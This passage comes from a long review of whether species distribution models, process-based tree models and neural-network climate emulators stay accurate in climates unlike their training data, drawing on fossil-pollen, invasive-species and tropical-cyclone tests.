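| 20 °C | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| 25 °C | 0.98 | 0.62 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| 30 °C | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.85 | 0.88 |

Regression extends its fitted curve beyond the data. At 30 °C, the first formula gives the plant a probability of occurrence near 1, and the second gives a probability near 0. A decision tree divides temperature into intervals and assigns one value to each, so every temperature beyond the last division gets the same score. A random forest averages many trees, so its predictions also become constant beyond their last divisions.

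MaxEnt fits an exponential function of the climate variables, which could rise or fall steeply outside the range of the data. By default, it therefore clamps the score, holding it at its value at the edge of that range. Climate envelopes, among the oldest methods, draw a box around the recorded climates and treat any climate outside it as unsuitable.

None of these behaviours is based on the plant's biology. Even clamping, which sounds cautious, involves an odd biological assumption, because a flat response implies that no amount of further heat makes any difference.

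Real forecasts diverge in the same way. In *Model-based uncertainty in species range prediction*, Pearson, Thuiller and colleagues (2006) applied nine widely used techniques to four species of the protea family in South Africa's Western Cape, using the same five input variables and the same distribution data for every technique. In the most extreme case, the predicted change in range by 2030 varied from a 92 per cent loss to a 322 per cent gain, depending on the technique. The team traced the differences to how each technique extrapolates and whether it uses absences as well as presences.

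Models also disagree about whole communities. *Re-Shuffling of Species with Climate Disruption* forecast which birds would live together in California between 2038 and 2070. At an intermediate level of detail, it projected that 18 to 50 per cent of the state would have a bird community unlike any present one, depending on the climate model and the algorithm.

Many ecologists respond by averaging the predictions of several algorithms. This protects against an unlucky choice of algorithm, but all the algorithms are fitted to the same records. When Veloz and colleagues tried averaging on fossil pollen, the averages predicted no better than single algorithms.

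### Forests of spruce and ash

Fossil pollen makes such tests possible. Lake mud preserves the pollen of nearby plants in layers that researchers can date, and the mix of pollen in each layer roughly reflects the mix of plants. Palaeoecologists compare the pollen of an ancient plant community with samples from modern lakes across the continent. If even the closest match is poor, they call the ancient community "no-analog".

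John Williams and Stephen Jackson reviewed these communities in *Novel climates, no-analog communities, and ecological surprises* (2007). Between about 17,000 and 12,000 years ago, spruce, now typical of the cold north, grew among broad-leaved trees such as ash, elm and hornbeam in large parts of the North American interior. No forest on the continent has that mixture today. The seasons also differed more than they do now, because Earth's orbit gave the northern hemisphere more sunlight in summer and less in winter. Williams and Jackson argued that the novel climates had produced the novel communities, as species responded individually to new combinations of conditions.

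Climate may not have been the only cause of the unusual mixture of trees. Jacquelyn Gill and colleagues (2009) took mud from a lake in Indiana and counted the spores of a fungus that grows on the dung of large herbivores. The spores declined before the mixture appeared, so mammoths, mastodons and other browsers may have been keeping the broad-leaved trees down until their own numbers collapsed. *Differing climatic mechanisms control transient and accumulated vegetation novelty* later compared eastern North America with Europe over the period since the ice age. On both continents, climate novelty predicted accumulated vegetation novelty better than the other climatic variables did. For more transient vegetation novelty in Europe, though, the relationship was the opposite of what was expected.

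Veloz and colleagues used the same forests to test species distribution models. They calibrated models for 20 kinds of pollen from eastern North America, mostly identified to genus, on data from 21,000 to 15,000 years ago, then used them to predict today's pollen. They had to rely on simulations of the ancient climate, mainly from CCSM3, an ancestor of CESM2, the model with the cloud problems. A second climate model, from Britain's Hadley Centre, gave much the same results.

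The model predicted oak reasonably well. The correlation between predicted and observed pollen fell from 0.79 within the calibration period to 0.47 for the present, but the predicted map still had oak in broadly the right places. The predictions for ash also looked fine within the calibration period, with a correlation of 0.64. For the present, the correlation was −0.17 because the model predicted almost no ash anywhere, although moderate amounts grow in the upper Midwest.

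The team also measured how far each realised niche had moved, using an index that is 1 if the past and present niches coincide and 0 if they don't overlap. Spruce scored 0.74, oak 0.51, elm 0.29 and ash 0.20. For 14 of the 20 kinds of plant, the team could reject the hypothesis that the two niches were equivalent. The models generally did better on plants whose niches had moved less, but the index explained only about a third of the variation in accuracy. The index can also differ from visual impressions, as with beech, which scores 0.10 but looks fairly stable when plotted against climate.

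Errors in the simulated climate or in the dates could make the niches seem to shift, and pollen identified only to genus could hide a change from one species of ash to another. Veloz and colleagues think neither problem fully explains the shift. The ash in the late-glacial woodland was probably black ash, which is still widespread but less abundant than it was then.

The team prefers a simple explanation, that ash always had a wide fundamental niche and occupied different parts of it as different climates became available. Evolution could also explain the niche shift, but it would have had to reverse itself twice in a few thousand years. Between 15,000 and 12,000 years ago the climate warmed, cooled and warmed again, and the niches of broad-leaved trees moved towards their present positions and back in step with it. If Gill and colleagues are right about the browsing animals, some of the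 shift may have had another cause, but a model calibrated on climate alone would fail in either case.

The models predicted the present better when calibrated on more varied data. As the team added later periods to the calibration data one millennium at a time, predictions improved for every group of plants, with an abrupt jump for trees when the team added data from 12,000 years ago.

### How accuracy falls with novelty

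Predicting across a shorter interval is easier because the climate has changed less. Pearman and colleagues (2008), in *Prediction of plant species distributions across six millennia*, compared model predictions with pollen from the middle of the present warm period. The models did well on species that kept nearly the same realised niche, which tended to be dominant competitors for light. A plausible reason is that a change of neighbours has less effect on a tree that overtops them, so where it grows depends more on climate. As Roberts and Hamann (2012) noted, Pearman's study and other early tests of this kind tried only one or two techniques each, so they couldn't separate the faults of a technique from those of the whole approach.

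*Controlled comparison of species- and community-level models across novel climates and communities* (Maguire, Nieto-Lugilde and colleagues, 2016) compared ten models. Five were ordinary species distribution models, which treat each species separately. The other five were their community-level counterparts, which fit all species at once, so that data on other species can inform the estimates for a poorly recorded one. The researchers used 19 kinds of pollen to calibrate every model on 20 periods within the last 21,000 years and project each one to 12 periods.

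Both types of model did well between similar climates, with AUC scores above 0.7. In the periods with the most novel climates and communities, the scores fell below 0.65, not far above the 0.5 expected from random guessing.

The models look worse on a second measure, the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, counting presence as 1 and absence as 0. Lower scores are better, and predicting a probability of 0.5 for every site gives a score of 0.25. In the most novel periods the models scored above 0.25, so predicting 0.5 everywhere would have been more accurate by this measure than using their probabilities.

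Community-level models lost less accuracy than single-species models as novelty increased, but the average differences in AUC were below 0.1. Maguire and colleagues also found that single-species models fitted the calibration data too closely, which may be why they tended to predict better than community-level models between similar periods but worse between dissimilar ones.

Some of the decline has causes other than novelty. The oldest periods have the strangest climates but also the fewest pollen sites, and the number used for calibration ranged from 72 to 276. When the team removed sites from a well-sampled period, the single-species models tended to become less accurate there too. The simulated climates may also be wrong, and the models had no variable for carbon dioxide, which was much scarcer in the glacial air and affects how much water plants need. The evidence that accuracy falls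 between dissimilar periods is therefore stronger than the evidence for how much of the fall is due to climate novelty alone.

Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2018), in *How will climate novelty influence ecological forecasts?*, used the relation between novelty and accuracy in the pollen record to estimate how well species distribution models will perform this century. Under a high-emission scenario, they expect North America's climate by the late twenty-first century to be at least as novel as at any time in the last 21,000 years. They project that accuracy will decline steadily over the coming decades. Their estimate is an extrapolation wherever future novelty exceeds the past peak.

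### Species on the wrong continent

Ecologists can test a model without simulated climates or pollen by calibrating it on an invasive species' native range and checking whether it predicts where the species settles on another continent. In *Species distribution models have limited spatial transferability for invasive species*, Liu, Wolter and colleagues (2020) gathered 65 studies of 235 species. They converted every measure of performance to a scale from 0 to 10, on which an AUC of 0.8 becomes 8 and guessing scores 5.

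Models scored 9.39 on average in the native range and 6.64 in the invaded one. Models for birds and mammals transferred best, at 7.33. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the strong influence of broad-scale climate on their distributions, whereas small organisms with short generations can adapt faster to new conditions. Models for aquatic species scored only 4.79, worse than guessing, though just nine studies covered these species and underwater records are patchy. Models for species introduced to Australia did fairly well (7.87), while those for Asian species in Europe did no better than chance (4.87).

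Models with more climate variables transferred less well, which fits the idea that a flexible model learns correlations that hold only in the calibration region. Models built from more recorded sites transferred better. MaxEnt and averages of several algorithms transferred no better than other techniques.

Liu and colleagues found no clear difference between models transferred only within climates shared by the native and invaded ranges and models transferred beyond them, which counts against the explanation from novel climates. Their comparison was crude because it relied on a yes-or-no label taken from each study's own account, and other research has found that models transfer better between similar climates. Still, a model could fail in a familiar climate because an invader usually leaves behind some of the competitors, predators and diseases that confined it at home. Its realised niche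 can then expand at once, without any change in its tolerances or exposure to a new climate.

In the same review, models calibrated on both ranges together performed almost as well in each range as a model made for that range alone. This gives some support to the common advice to use every available record, but it doesn't show whether the models transfer to new regions, because no third continent was held back for testing.

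### The case for using them

One argument for species distribution models is that correlative models need little data. They require a few dozen sites where the species has been recorded and free climate maps. For most of the world's species, nobody has measured any of the parameters that a process-based model such as PHENOFIT needs. A conservation agency that has to consider a thousand species this year may have no other quantitative method.

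The models do describe present ranges very well, with a native-range score of 9.39. Hijmans (2006) counts their correct predictions of invasions from one continent to another as some support for using them under climate change. Their predictions for oak were tolerably accurate over 15,000 years. The pollen tests justify moderate confidence in predictions for the next decade or two in places whose climate will still resemble some present climate.

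Success over short periods can be misleading, though. Rapacciuolo, Roy and colleagues (2012), in *Climatic Associations of British Species Distributions Show Good Transferability in Time*, tested models against recent changes in the ranges of British plants, birds and butterflies. The models transferred well overall but were poor at predicting where ranges had changed, which is what conservationists need to know. For example, if a butterfly occupied 500 of 1,000 map squares, then left 30 of them and colonised 30 others, a forecast of no change would be right for 94 per cent of the squares but wrong for all 60 that changed.

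Defenders can also reply that a modeller doesn't have to trust the whole map. In 2010, Jane Elith, Michael Kearney and Steven Phillips proposed the MESS range check in a paper on modelling species whose ranges are shifting, using the cane toad's spread through Australia as an example. They suggested mapping the out-of-range areas, then making a second map of which variable is furthest out of range, so that a biologist can judge whether that variable matters for the species.

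Such warnings are now common. The fruit-fly study included a MESS map and switched off extrapolation in MaxEnt, which restricted its projections to climates found in the calibration data. *Intraspecific Niche Evolution in a Drought Deciduous Shrub* (2026) used the program ExDet, which marks new combinations of values separately from out-of-range values.

Leaving novel climates blank on the map is a good solution to the problem in the table of algorithms, because it avoids making unreliable predictions at 30 °C. But it reduces the map's coverage, and the blank areas are often the ones that prompted the study. It also doesn't account for enemies, diseases or unfinished migrations. A novelty map compares only climates, so it would not have flagged a pine forest whose winters had become mild enough for beetles but still resembled winters elsewhere in the pine's range.

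An ecologist could instead try to identify the species for which the correlative approach is likely to work. The tests suggest that these include dominant trees, and birds and mammals more than aquatic animals. Veloz and colleagues also found that models with better scores within the calibration period tended to predict present distributions better. But those scores explained only about a third of the differences between plants, and they were consistently too high. Most screenings would have accepted ash, for example, which scored 0.64.

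## Do process-based ecological models predict better in novel climates?

Correlative models predicted poorly in the pollen tests. In two large tests, one on European trees and one on Australian acacias and eucalypts, process-based models predicted better than correlative ones in unfamiliar climates. But neither test establishes how much of the improvement comes from the mechanisms, and process-based models can fail badly when a measurement is wrong or a process is missing.

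### From daily weather to a tree's range

The tree model PHENOFIT assumes that a tree has to fit its yearly cycle to the seasons. Leaves that open too early freeze, and fruit that sets too late never ripens. *Phenology Is a Major Determinant of Tree Species Range* (Chuine and Beaubien, 2001) used the model to argue that the timing of these events largely determines where trees grow.

Many temperate trees need a period of cold, called chilling, before warmth can open their buds. *New citizen science initiative enhances flowering onset predictions for fruit trees* describes this process in orchards, where the warm phase is called forcing. Suppose a tree needs 90 days below 10 °C, then 150 degree-days above 5 °C (a day averaging 11 °C contributes six). If the cold days begin on 1 November, chilling ends on 29 January. If temperatures then stay below 5 °C until March, and March averages 10 °C,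 the calculated date for the buds to open is 30 March.

A simpler model that ignores chilling and adds up warmth from 1 February gives the same date. Suppose the climate warms, so that the cold days don't begin until 1 December, February averages 8 °C and March 11 °C. The simpler model predicts open buds on 11 March. The model with chilling doesn't start adding up warmth until 1 March, and predicts 25 March. A hard frost on 15 March would hit young leaves according to the simpler model and closed buds according to the other, and records of past springs could not have shown which model was right.

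*The Impact of Winter and Spring Temperatures on Temperate Tree Budburst Dates* describes a warming experiment that had this problem. A model without chilling did as well as one with it, but the trees may have had enough cold before the experiment began.

PHENOFIT then simulates the rest of the tree's year and the damage at each stage. *Bring in the genes* describes a different beech model in which an adult tree loses its leaves and flowers if the temperature drops below −2 °C after the buds open.

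For each year, PHENOFIT calculates a tree's probability of survival and the share of its fruits that escape injury and ripen, and uses their product as a measure of fitness. If a tree has a 98 per cent chance of surviving and 35 per cent of its fruits ripen unharmed, its fitness is 0.98 × 0.35 ≈ 0.34. Where summers are too cool to ripen any fruit, fitness is zero even if every adult tree survives.

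According to CAPSIS, the forest-modelling platform that distributes PHENOFIT, the model does not use a species' observed distribution, so ecologists can test its predictions against a map of where the species grows today. Gauzere, Teuf and colleagues (2020), in *Where is the optimum*, ran this test for beech, sessile oak and silver fir and obtained AUC scores between 0.72 and 0.88.

For animals, Michael Kearney and Warren Porter described a more physical approach in *Mechanistic niche modelling* (2009). Their models find the body temperature at which an animal gains and loses heat at the same rate:

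absorbed radiation + metabolic heat = emitted radiation + convection + conduction + evaporation

A lizard basking in air at 20 °C can have a body temperature of 35 °C, so air temperature alone is a poor guide to what it can do. The model uses a heat budget to calculate body temperature, then works out how long the animal can be active, how much food and water it needs, and whether it has energy left to reproduce. The heat budget transfers to a new climate because it is based on physical law, like the radiation code in a climate model. PHENOFIT is not built around such a law, because the parameters in its budburst formula are fitted to recorded dates.

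### Twelve thousand years of European forests

Van der Meersch and colleagues tested PHENOFIT and CASTANEA, the model of a tree's carbon and water, alongside five correlative methods. They hindcast the ranges of beech, silver fir, holm oak, pedunculate oak and sessile oak over the last 12,000 years. Every model used the same simulated past climate to map suitable land every 250 years.

Trees take time to spread into suitable land, so the team ran every map through the same simulation of seed dispersal. The simulation began about 12,000 years ago, with each species on the land that the model mapped as suitable for that time. The species could then spread once a year across a 500-metre grid, mostly over short distances but occasionally over long ones.

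The team then compared the simulated forests with fossil pollen in 500-year intervals. They counted beech or fir as present at a site if it supplied at least 1 per cent of the pollen, and oak if it supplied at least 2.5 per cent. They used one pollen group for the two deciduous oaks, so the five species gave four groups to test. The score was the Sørensen index:

score = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses)

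A hit is a site where both the model and the pollen show the tree. With 50 hits, 30 false alarms and 10 misses, a model scores 100/140, or 0.71. Correct absences don't count, so a model can't get a high score just by predicting that a rare tree is absent from most sites.

All the models became less accurate as the climate became less like that of the twentieth century. To compare how quickly accuracy fell, the team regressed the score on climatic dissimilarity, which runs from 0 (identical climates) to 1 (no overlap). The slopes are on a log-odds scale, so the last column of the table gives the score that a model starting at 0.70 would have after dissimilarity rises by 0.2, about the range covered since 11,500 years ago.

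| Models | Slope | 95 per cent interval | Score of 0.70 falls to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlative | −11.0 | −13.2 to −8.91 | 0.21 |
| Process-based, fitted to distribution maps | −6.07 | −8.62 to −3.55 | 0.41 |
| Process-based, parameters from measurements and expert knowledge | −4.44 | −7.07 to −1.77 | 0.49 |

The correlative models scored significantly lower than both process-based groups for periods before 8,200 years ago. The team found no significant difference for later periods, although the correlative models fit today's distributions more closely. Under a moderate emission scenario, Europe's climate by 2060 could differ from the twentieth century's as much as it did at the most dissimilar point in the early periods the team compared.

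### Equations or calibration?

Ordinary correlative models and process-based models differ in both their equations and the data used to set their parameters. If a process-based model predicts better, its advantage could come from describing the effects of frost and drought, or from using laboratory and field measurements that don't depend on where the species happens to live.

The fitted versions of PHENOFIT and CASTANEA make it possible to tell these explanations apart, because they are calibrated on the same data as the correlative models but use different equations. An algorithm fits them by trying many sets of parameter values, comparing the resulting maps with distribution records, and sampling new sets near the best ones. This takes roughly one to ten days of computing time, according to slides by Van der Meersch and Chuine (2025), *Reliability of species distribution model projections*.

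The fitted versions did not lose accuracy as fast as the correlative models, which suggests that the advantage did not come from measured parameters. They scored about as well as the versions with measured parameters in the early period and better in the later period. Van der Meersch and colleagues conclude that the mechanisms matter more than the method of calibration.

PHENOFIT and CASTANEA include far more of what limits a tree than the seed-ripening model in the frost example, so their parameters were fitted within a better model structure. The team warns that this still doesn't guarantee correct parameter values. The fitted versions also have a somewhat steeper slope than the measured ones, but the intervals overlap so much that the difference could be chance.

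### How much the pollen can show

The process-based models lose their advantage if the simulations start 11,500 years ago or later. The advantage comes from the first few simulated centuries, when Europe was emerging from a cold spell and its climate differed from the twentieth century's about as much as the team expects it to by the end of this century. The process-based models apparently placed the first trees more accurately. For example, some models started with no holm oak in southern Spain and so failed to predict it across large areas thousands of years later.

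This period is the most relevant in the study but has the least direct evidence. The team could not check the starting maps against pollen, so they had to infer the maps' quality from the forests that followed. Those later forests are not independent tests, because one bad starting map can cause errors in a whole series of maps. The climate was also becoming more familiar while trees had more time to recover from a bad starting map, so the slopes probably reflect both changes.

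The past climate data were monthly output from the climate model HadCM3B, and the team used a statistical weather generator to produce the daily values that PHENOFIT needs. The actual dates of spring frosts 12,000 years ago are therefore still unknown. Errors in the simulated climate would affect every model, but perhaps not equally, since a correlative model uses seasonal summaries and PHENOFIT can respond to one cold night.

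The result also varies between kinds of tree. For deciduous oaks, the correlative models lost accuracy much faster than the process-based ones, but for beech, the accuracy of all the models declined similarly. For holm oak, all the models performed poorly even in recent millennia. No model simulated deciduous oaks reaching the British Isles before the rising sea opened the Strait of Dover. People or jays may have carried acorns farther than the dispersal simulation allowed, or all the models may have started the oaks too far south.

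### Acacias and eucalypts outside Australia

Higgins, Larcombe and colleagues (2020), in *Predictive ability of a process-based versus a correlative species distribution model*, tested both kinds of model without reconstructing the past. They calibrated models for 664 Australian acacias and eucalypts in Australia, then predicted where people had recorded these species on other continents. Only 46 species had enough records abroad for the comparison.

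The correlative model was MaxEnt. The process-based model, TTR-SDM, simulates a plant's growth month by month from the carbon its leaves take in and the nitrogen its roots take up. The general shape of each response is fixed in advance. Carbon uptake, for instance, rises with soil moisture and then levels off, but as temperature increases it rises, plateaus and then falls. The most limiting factor determines uptake, so cold can limit growth in winter and drought can limit it in summer. The simulation runs until the plant's mass is steady, then converts that mass into a probability of occurrence.

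The team fitted the model's 29 parameters to the same Australian records that MaxEnt used. In a second version, they used the Farquhar model, a standard description of leaf biochemistry, to calculate photosynthesis, leaving 21 parameters to fit.

| Model | Median AUC in Australia (664 species) | Median AUC elsewhere (46 species) |
|---|---|---|
| MaxEnt | 0.99 | 0.59 |
| TTR-SDM, standard | 0.97 | 0.73 |
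| TTR-SDM with Farquhar photosynthesis | 0.97 | 0.76 |

MaxEnt performed better than the process-based model within Australia but worse elsewhere. At sites that resembled Australia, all three models were about equally likely to predict a recorded plant correctly. As sites became less similar, MaxEnt's success rate fell fastest and the Farquhar version's fell slowest. *Acacia saligna*, a wattle recorded in 322 grid cells outside Australia, is an extreme case. MaxEnt correctly predicted it in 69 of those cells, the standard process-based model in 219 and the Farquhar version in 262. MaxEnt predicted the wattle in South Africa's Western Cape but not in Ethiopia, Mexico, California or the Iberian Peninsula, where it also grows.

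Higgins and colleagues acknowledge that their set-up favoured the process-based model. They chose the environmental variables to suit TTR-SDM and ran MaxEnt on its default settings, with fewer sampled absences than usual. A carefully tuned MaxEnt might have narrowed the gap. Two smaller, earlier comparisons gave no clear answer. Farzin Shabani and colleagues tried six models on eight plants introduced to Australia, and none was consistently best. Roger Magarey and colleagues tried four models on six species that invaded the United States, but did not trust the data enough to say which was best.

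The process-based model may also have predicted better because its response curves are inflexible, whether or not its biology is right. The curves can't fit every chance pattern in the Australian records, which, as Higgins and colleagues point out, makes overfitting less likely. A correlative model restricted to equally simple curves might transfer just as well. Results from the Farquhar version don't show whether biology or simplicity is responsible, because it contains more established biology but also has eight fewer parameters to fit.

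A direct test would compare the process-based model with a version that has the same number of adjustable parameters but a deliberately wrong mechanism. If both predicted equally well in novel climates, the original model's performance would be due to its simplicity rather than its mechanism. Neither the Australian study nor the European one made this comparison.

### Virtual species and British birds

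Ecologists can avoid the gaps in real records by inventing a species and simulating its whole history. In *Benchmarking novel approaches for modelling species range dynamics* (2016), Damaris Zurell and colleagues used this approach to compare purely correlative models, hybrids that added dispersal or population growth, and a process-based model of range dynamics. The process-based model predicted slightly better under the current climate. Under climate change, none of the hybrid or process-based models was clearly best, but all of them predicted substantially better than the purely correlative ones.

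The ranking changed when the team gave the virtual species more complicated population dynamics and interactions with other species. A correlative model with only dispersal added was then often the most reliable. When many processes affect a species, a model that adds several of them but leaves out others may do worse than one that adds a single important process.

Damien Fordham and colleagues found a similarly mixed result for 20 British breeding birds in *How complex should models be?* (2018). They calibrated models on data from around 1970 and checked the forecasts against data from around 2010. Models with dispersal and population dynamics tended to better predict which places birds would gain or lose. Simpler climate-based models did as well or better at predicting how much each bird's total range would grow or shrink. A conservation agency that wants to know which species face the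 largest losses might therefore gain little from the more complex model.

Tests like these are rare. In 2023 David Uribe-Rivera and colleagues reviewed models of range change and counted 29 process-explicit types. For only nine had anyone tested whether the added processes improved predictions for another period. They found no study that compared how well such models and simpler ones kept their accuracy when moved from one period to another. Nobody had tested the benefit of adding physiology in this way, although physiology is the basis of PHENOFIT. (The Australian study does not contradict this, since it moved models between places.)

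Van der Meersch and colleagues filled part of that gap in 2025, for a few of the world's best-studied trees. Matsui, in *Assessing the Transferability of Species Distribution Models* (April 2026), still called the broader problem of assessing transferability "a major knowledge gap". That study compared ways of validating MaxEnt, using three invasive plants on different continents, and did not include a process-based model.

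### When the correct equations lose

A model with the right equations can forecast less accurately than one with no mechanism. Charles Perretti, Stephan Munch and George Sugihara showed this in *Model-free forecasting outperforms the correct mechanistic model for simulated and experimental data* (2013). They generated population counts from four known models, added noise, and fitted the same equations to the noisy counts. They compared the resulting forecasts with those of a model-free method, which searches a population's history for moments that resemble the present and bases its forecast on what happened next.

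The model-free method gave more accurate short-term forecasts for both the simulated populations and laboratory colonies of flour beetles. The correct equations were less accurate because fitting them often produced parameter values far from the true ones.

A small error in a parameter can be enough. Suppose an insect population, as a fraction x of its maximum, changes each year according to

next year's x = r × x × (1 − x)

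with a true r of 3.8. An ecologist has the right equation but estimates r as 3.7. Starting from 0.5, the true population after one year is 0.95 and the forecast is 0.93. After five years the true value is 0.23 and the forecast is 0.66. An error of less than 3 per cent in r has made the forecast useless.

Florian Hartig and Carsten Dormann replied to Perretti and colleagues that the true model did poorly because of how it was fitted, and that it does better with a more suitable method. That seems a fair defence of mechanistic models, but it also means that the right equations are of little use until someone can estimate their parameters. The experiment also provides little evidence about novel climates, because a method that searches the past for a similar moment won't find one when conditions have no precedent.

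Range models are less sensitive than yearly population forecasts because they usually average over decades of weather. They are most vulnerable near the edges of a range, where forecasts of range change need to be accurate. Gauzere and colleagues used PHENOFIT to compute how a tree's reproductive success depends on the date its buds open, at different elevations in two Pyrenean valleys. At higher elevations, the best date is later and fewer dates allow high success. A week's error in the budburst formula might therefore do little harm in the valley but make the model predict that the species is absent near its upper limit.

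Some parameters are easy to measure and nearly the same throughout a species, such as the level of water stress at which air blocks half the vessels in a tree's wood. Others vary between local populations, and ecologists can't yet measure some properties of dormant buds. A value measured in a growth chamber may not hold in a forest, where many other conditions affect the same process. Adding parameters can also make predictions worse. In the budburst experiment, several of the more elaborate models performed poorly, possibly because they had too many parameters for the data.

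### Missing processes

In *How Can Model Comparison Help Improving Species Distribution Models*, Gritti, Gaucherel and colleagues (2013) compared PHENOFIT with a correlative model, STASH, on the present European ranges of three trees. PHENOFIT scored slightly lower on beech (AUC 0.78 against 0.84) and pedunculate oak (0.79 against 0.85), and slightly higher on Scots pine (0.68 against 0.64). They traced some of PHENOFIT's errors to particular gaps.

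That is a good result for a model that had never used the distribution maps. But PHENOFIT treats soil water crudely, so it exaggerated drought along the eastern limits of beech and oak. It also predicted too little Scots pine in Scandinavia, probably because the pines there leaf and flower at times adapted to the local climate. The team had no Scandinavian leafing or flowering records to model this.

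Invasive populations can also differ from their source populations. *Powerful yet challenging*, a review of physiological models for invasive species by Fenollosa, Pang and colleagues, describes the hottentot-fig, a South African plant now widespread in Europe. Under controlled conditions, plants from the native and invaded ranges responded differently to temperature. A model with parameters measured on South African plants could therefore be wrong about European ones, even with perfect measurements and the right equations.

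PHENOFIT4, the version used in the European pollen test, simulates a single average tree with no neighbours. A model without competition can predict that a species is present where competitors would exclude it. PHENOFIT5, now also available in CAPSIS, simulates trees of several species and ages competing for light and water.

Fitting to distribution maps can hide this error without correcting it. Suppose beech tolerates dry summers but is absent from dry places because another tree outcompetes it there. The fitting algorithm can match the map only by making beech more sensitive to drought than it really is. The model then predicts correctly only where the competitor is present. Higgins and colleagues suggest that something like this contributed to the poor predictions outside Australia, where the plants grew among entirely different species. Their process-based model did better than MaxEnt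 there, but it was fitted to the same records, so its parameters could also reflect the effects of competition.

### What the models cost

Fenollosa and colleagues found that researchers had applied physiological models to few invasive species, mainly insects and plants, and attributed this to the amount of data the models require. Gauzere and colleagues had too few observations, even for major European trees, to give each population its own response to climate, so they had to use one set of parameters per species. Malchow (2024) notes that estimating parameters can also be complex for models that simulate how populations change.

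Process-based models are much easier to build when they are fitted to distribution records. Half the Australian species had fewer than about 100 presence records, and the team could still fit a model of plant growth to each. Someone has to understand the biology well enough to write the equations, but the model can then use much the same data as a correlative one. It also inherits some of the faults in those data.

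Van der Meersch and colleagues still recommend correlative models for moderate climate change and for studies of hundreds of species. For large changes, the choice of model can alter the forecast. Earlier comparisons often found that process-based models projected smaller range changes than correlative ones. In Van der Meersch and Chuine's analysis of future tree ranges, the type of ecological model contributed more uncertainty than either the climate model or the emission scenario.

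## What happens when a climate model is learned from data instead?

Process-based and correlative range models usually differ in more than their mechanisms. Climate science offers a closer comparison, because researchers now train neural networks, called climate emulators, to simulate the same atmosphere and ocean that conventional models compute from physical laws. How an emulator behaves in a warmer world depends on whether it has learned something equivalent to those laws or only a good summary of past weather.

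### Learning the next six hours

Many emulators learn from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physical weather model. Each training example pairs the state of the global atmosphere at one moment with its state some hours later, often six. Beucler, Neelin and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Pathways from Weather to Climate*, write the learned step as

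x(t + Δt) = x(t) + f(x(t))

Here x contains the temperature, wind and humidity in every grid cell, and f is a neural network. Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce the average squared difference between the computed state and the recorded one. To simulate a longer period, modellers feed each output back in as the next input, so a year takes 1,460 six-hour steps.

One such emulator, ACE2, takes sea temperature, sea ice, sunlight and carbon dioxide as given and computes the rest of the atmosphere. Its developers force it to conserve dry air and balance its moisture budget, but it learns nearly everything else from data. It runs about 130 times as fast as the physical model its developers compared it with.

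The function f is correlative by the definition used for species models, because it is fitted to sequences of past states. But physical laws produced those states. Most of the air in a warmer climate would still be in familiar states, so a network that reproduced the laws closely enough would transfer to that climate, just as a physical model does.

Training on squared error creates a separate problem. Suppose a storm will add 20 metres per second to the wind in one of two neighbouring cells, with equal probability. A forecast that picks one cell has a total squared error of either 0 or 800, and 400 on average. A forecast of 10 metres per second in both cells always has an error of 200. Training therefore favours the second forecast, a weak, smeared-out storm that cannot occur.

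*Weather Emulators at the Frontier of Heat Extremes Predictability* (Decancq, Mortier and colleagues, 2026) reports this smoothing in forecasts 10 to 15 days ahead. Of the six emulators it compares, FuXi had the lowest average temperature error but severely underestimated the extent of extreme heat. FuXi switches to a separate network for the last five days, and its maps become abruptly smoother on day 11. Newer emulators reduce the problem by generating a set of possible outcomes instead of one average.

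NeuralGCM is a hybrid model that solves the equations for large-scale flow conventionally and replaces the parameterizations with a neural network. Its developers trained the network on the gap between the output of the flow equations and ERA5, using forecasts from six hours to five days long. NeuralGCM has no input for greenhouse gases, so warming can affect it only through the sea temperatures and sea ice that modellers supply.

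### Storms stronger than any in the training data

Weather researchers call an event a gray swan if it is physically possible but so rare that the training data contain no example. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) created gray swans by removing storms from the training data of an emulator called FourCastNet. They trained one version on all the ERA5 data for 1979 to 2015. For another, they removed every sample with a Category 3 to 5 tropical cyclone anywhere in the world, and for others they removed such storms only from the North Atlantic or only from the western Pacific. They then tested the emulator on 20 Category 5 cyclones from 2018 to 2023.

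All versions of the emulator were about equally accurate for global weather. But according to envfluids, the research group behind the study, the emulator could not forecast cyclones stronger than any in its training data. It showed promise in forecasting strong storms in one region after training on strong storms in another.

The same equations of motion govern a Category 2 storm and a Category 5 storm, so a physical model doesn't need past examples of the stronger one. FourCastNet had learned a relation that worked for the storms it was trained on but not for stronger ones, and this failure was not visible in its global score.

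The partial success across ocean basins suggested that an emulator might forecast an event that is new to one region if similar events have occurred elsewhere. Sun, Hassanzadeh and three colleagues tested this in *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* (2026), using the rain that flooded Dubai in April 2024, which was roughly twice the largest total in the training data for the region. Two emulators, GraphCast and AIFS, still forecast it up to eight days ahead, according to *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (2026). Sun and colleagues call this kind of transfer "translocation", and it may work when the training data contain a good analog from another region.

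An emulator trained on the whole globe has the largest calibration region available, so it may cope with weather that is new to one place but has occurred elsewhere. But as the hottest parts of the tropics warm, there are no hotter places in the training data for it to learn from.

Recent emulators also forecast strong cyclones well when their training data include such storms. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) evaluated three probabilistic emulators on 178 tropical cyclones. The two in operational use improved on the European weather centre's physical forecasts, and their relative advantage was larger near cyclones than over the whole globe. These models' training data included strong storms, so the result doesn't contradict the FourCastNet experiment, but it shows that FourCastNet's failure was not due to a general inability to represent cyclones. Beucler and colleagues cite studies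 in which emulators did worse than physical models on record-breaking events.

### Trained in winter, tested in summer

A warmer climate changes ordinary weather as well as extremes. In *No Epoch Like the Present*, Stanley-Clamp, Christensen and colleagues (2026) used the seasons to measure how the error of learned parameterizations grows as conditions move away from the training data. These parameterizations could serve as the learned part of a hybrid model.

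The training data came from a ten-year simulation by a climate model with a detailed cloud model inside each grid cell. Stanley-Clamp and colleagues took seven network designs, including five of the best entries in a public competition. They trained each design separately on each of the four seasons in each of four regions, three times with different random starting points, which produced 336 models. They then tested each model on the other three seasons in its region, for a total of 1,008 tests.

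Raw errors would have been misleading, because some seasons are harder to predict than others. The team therefore divided each model's error by that of a model trained on the test season itself. If a winter-trained model has an error of 6 in summer and a summer-trained model has an error of 4, the ratio is 1.5. They measured the size of the shift between two seasons as the energy distance:

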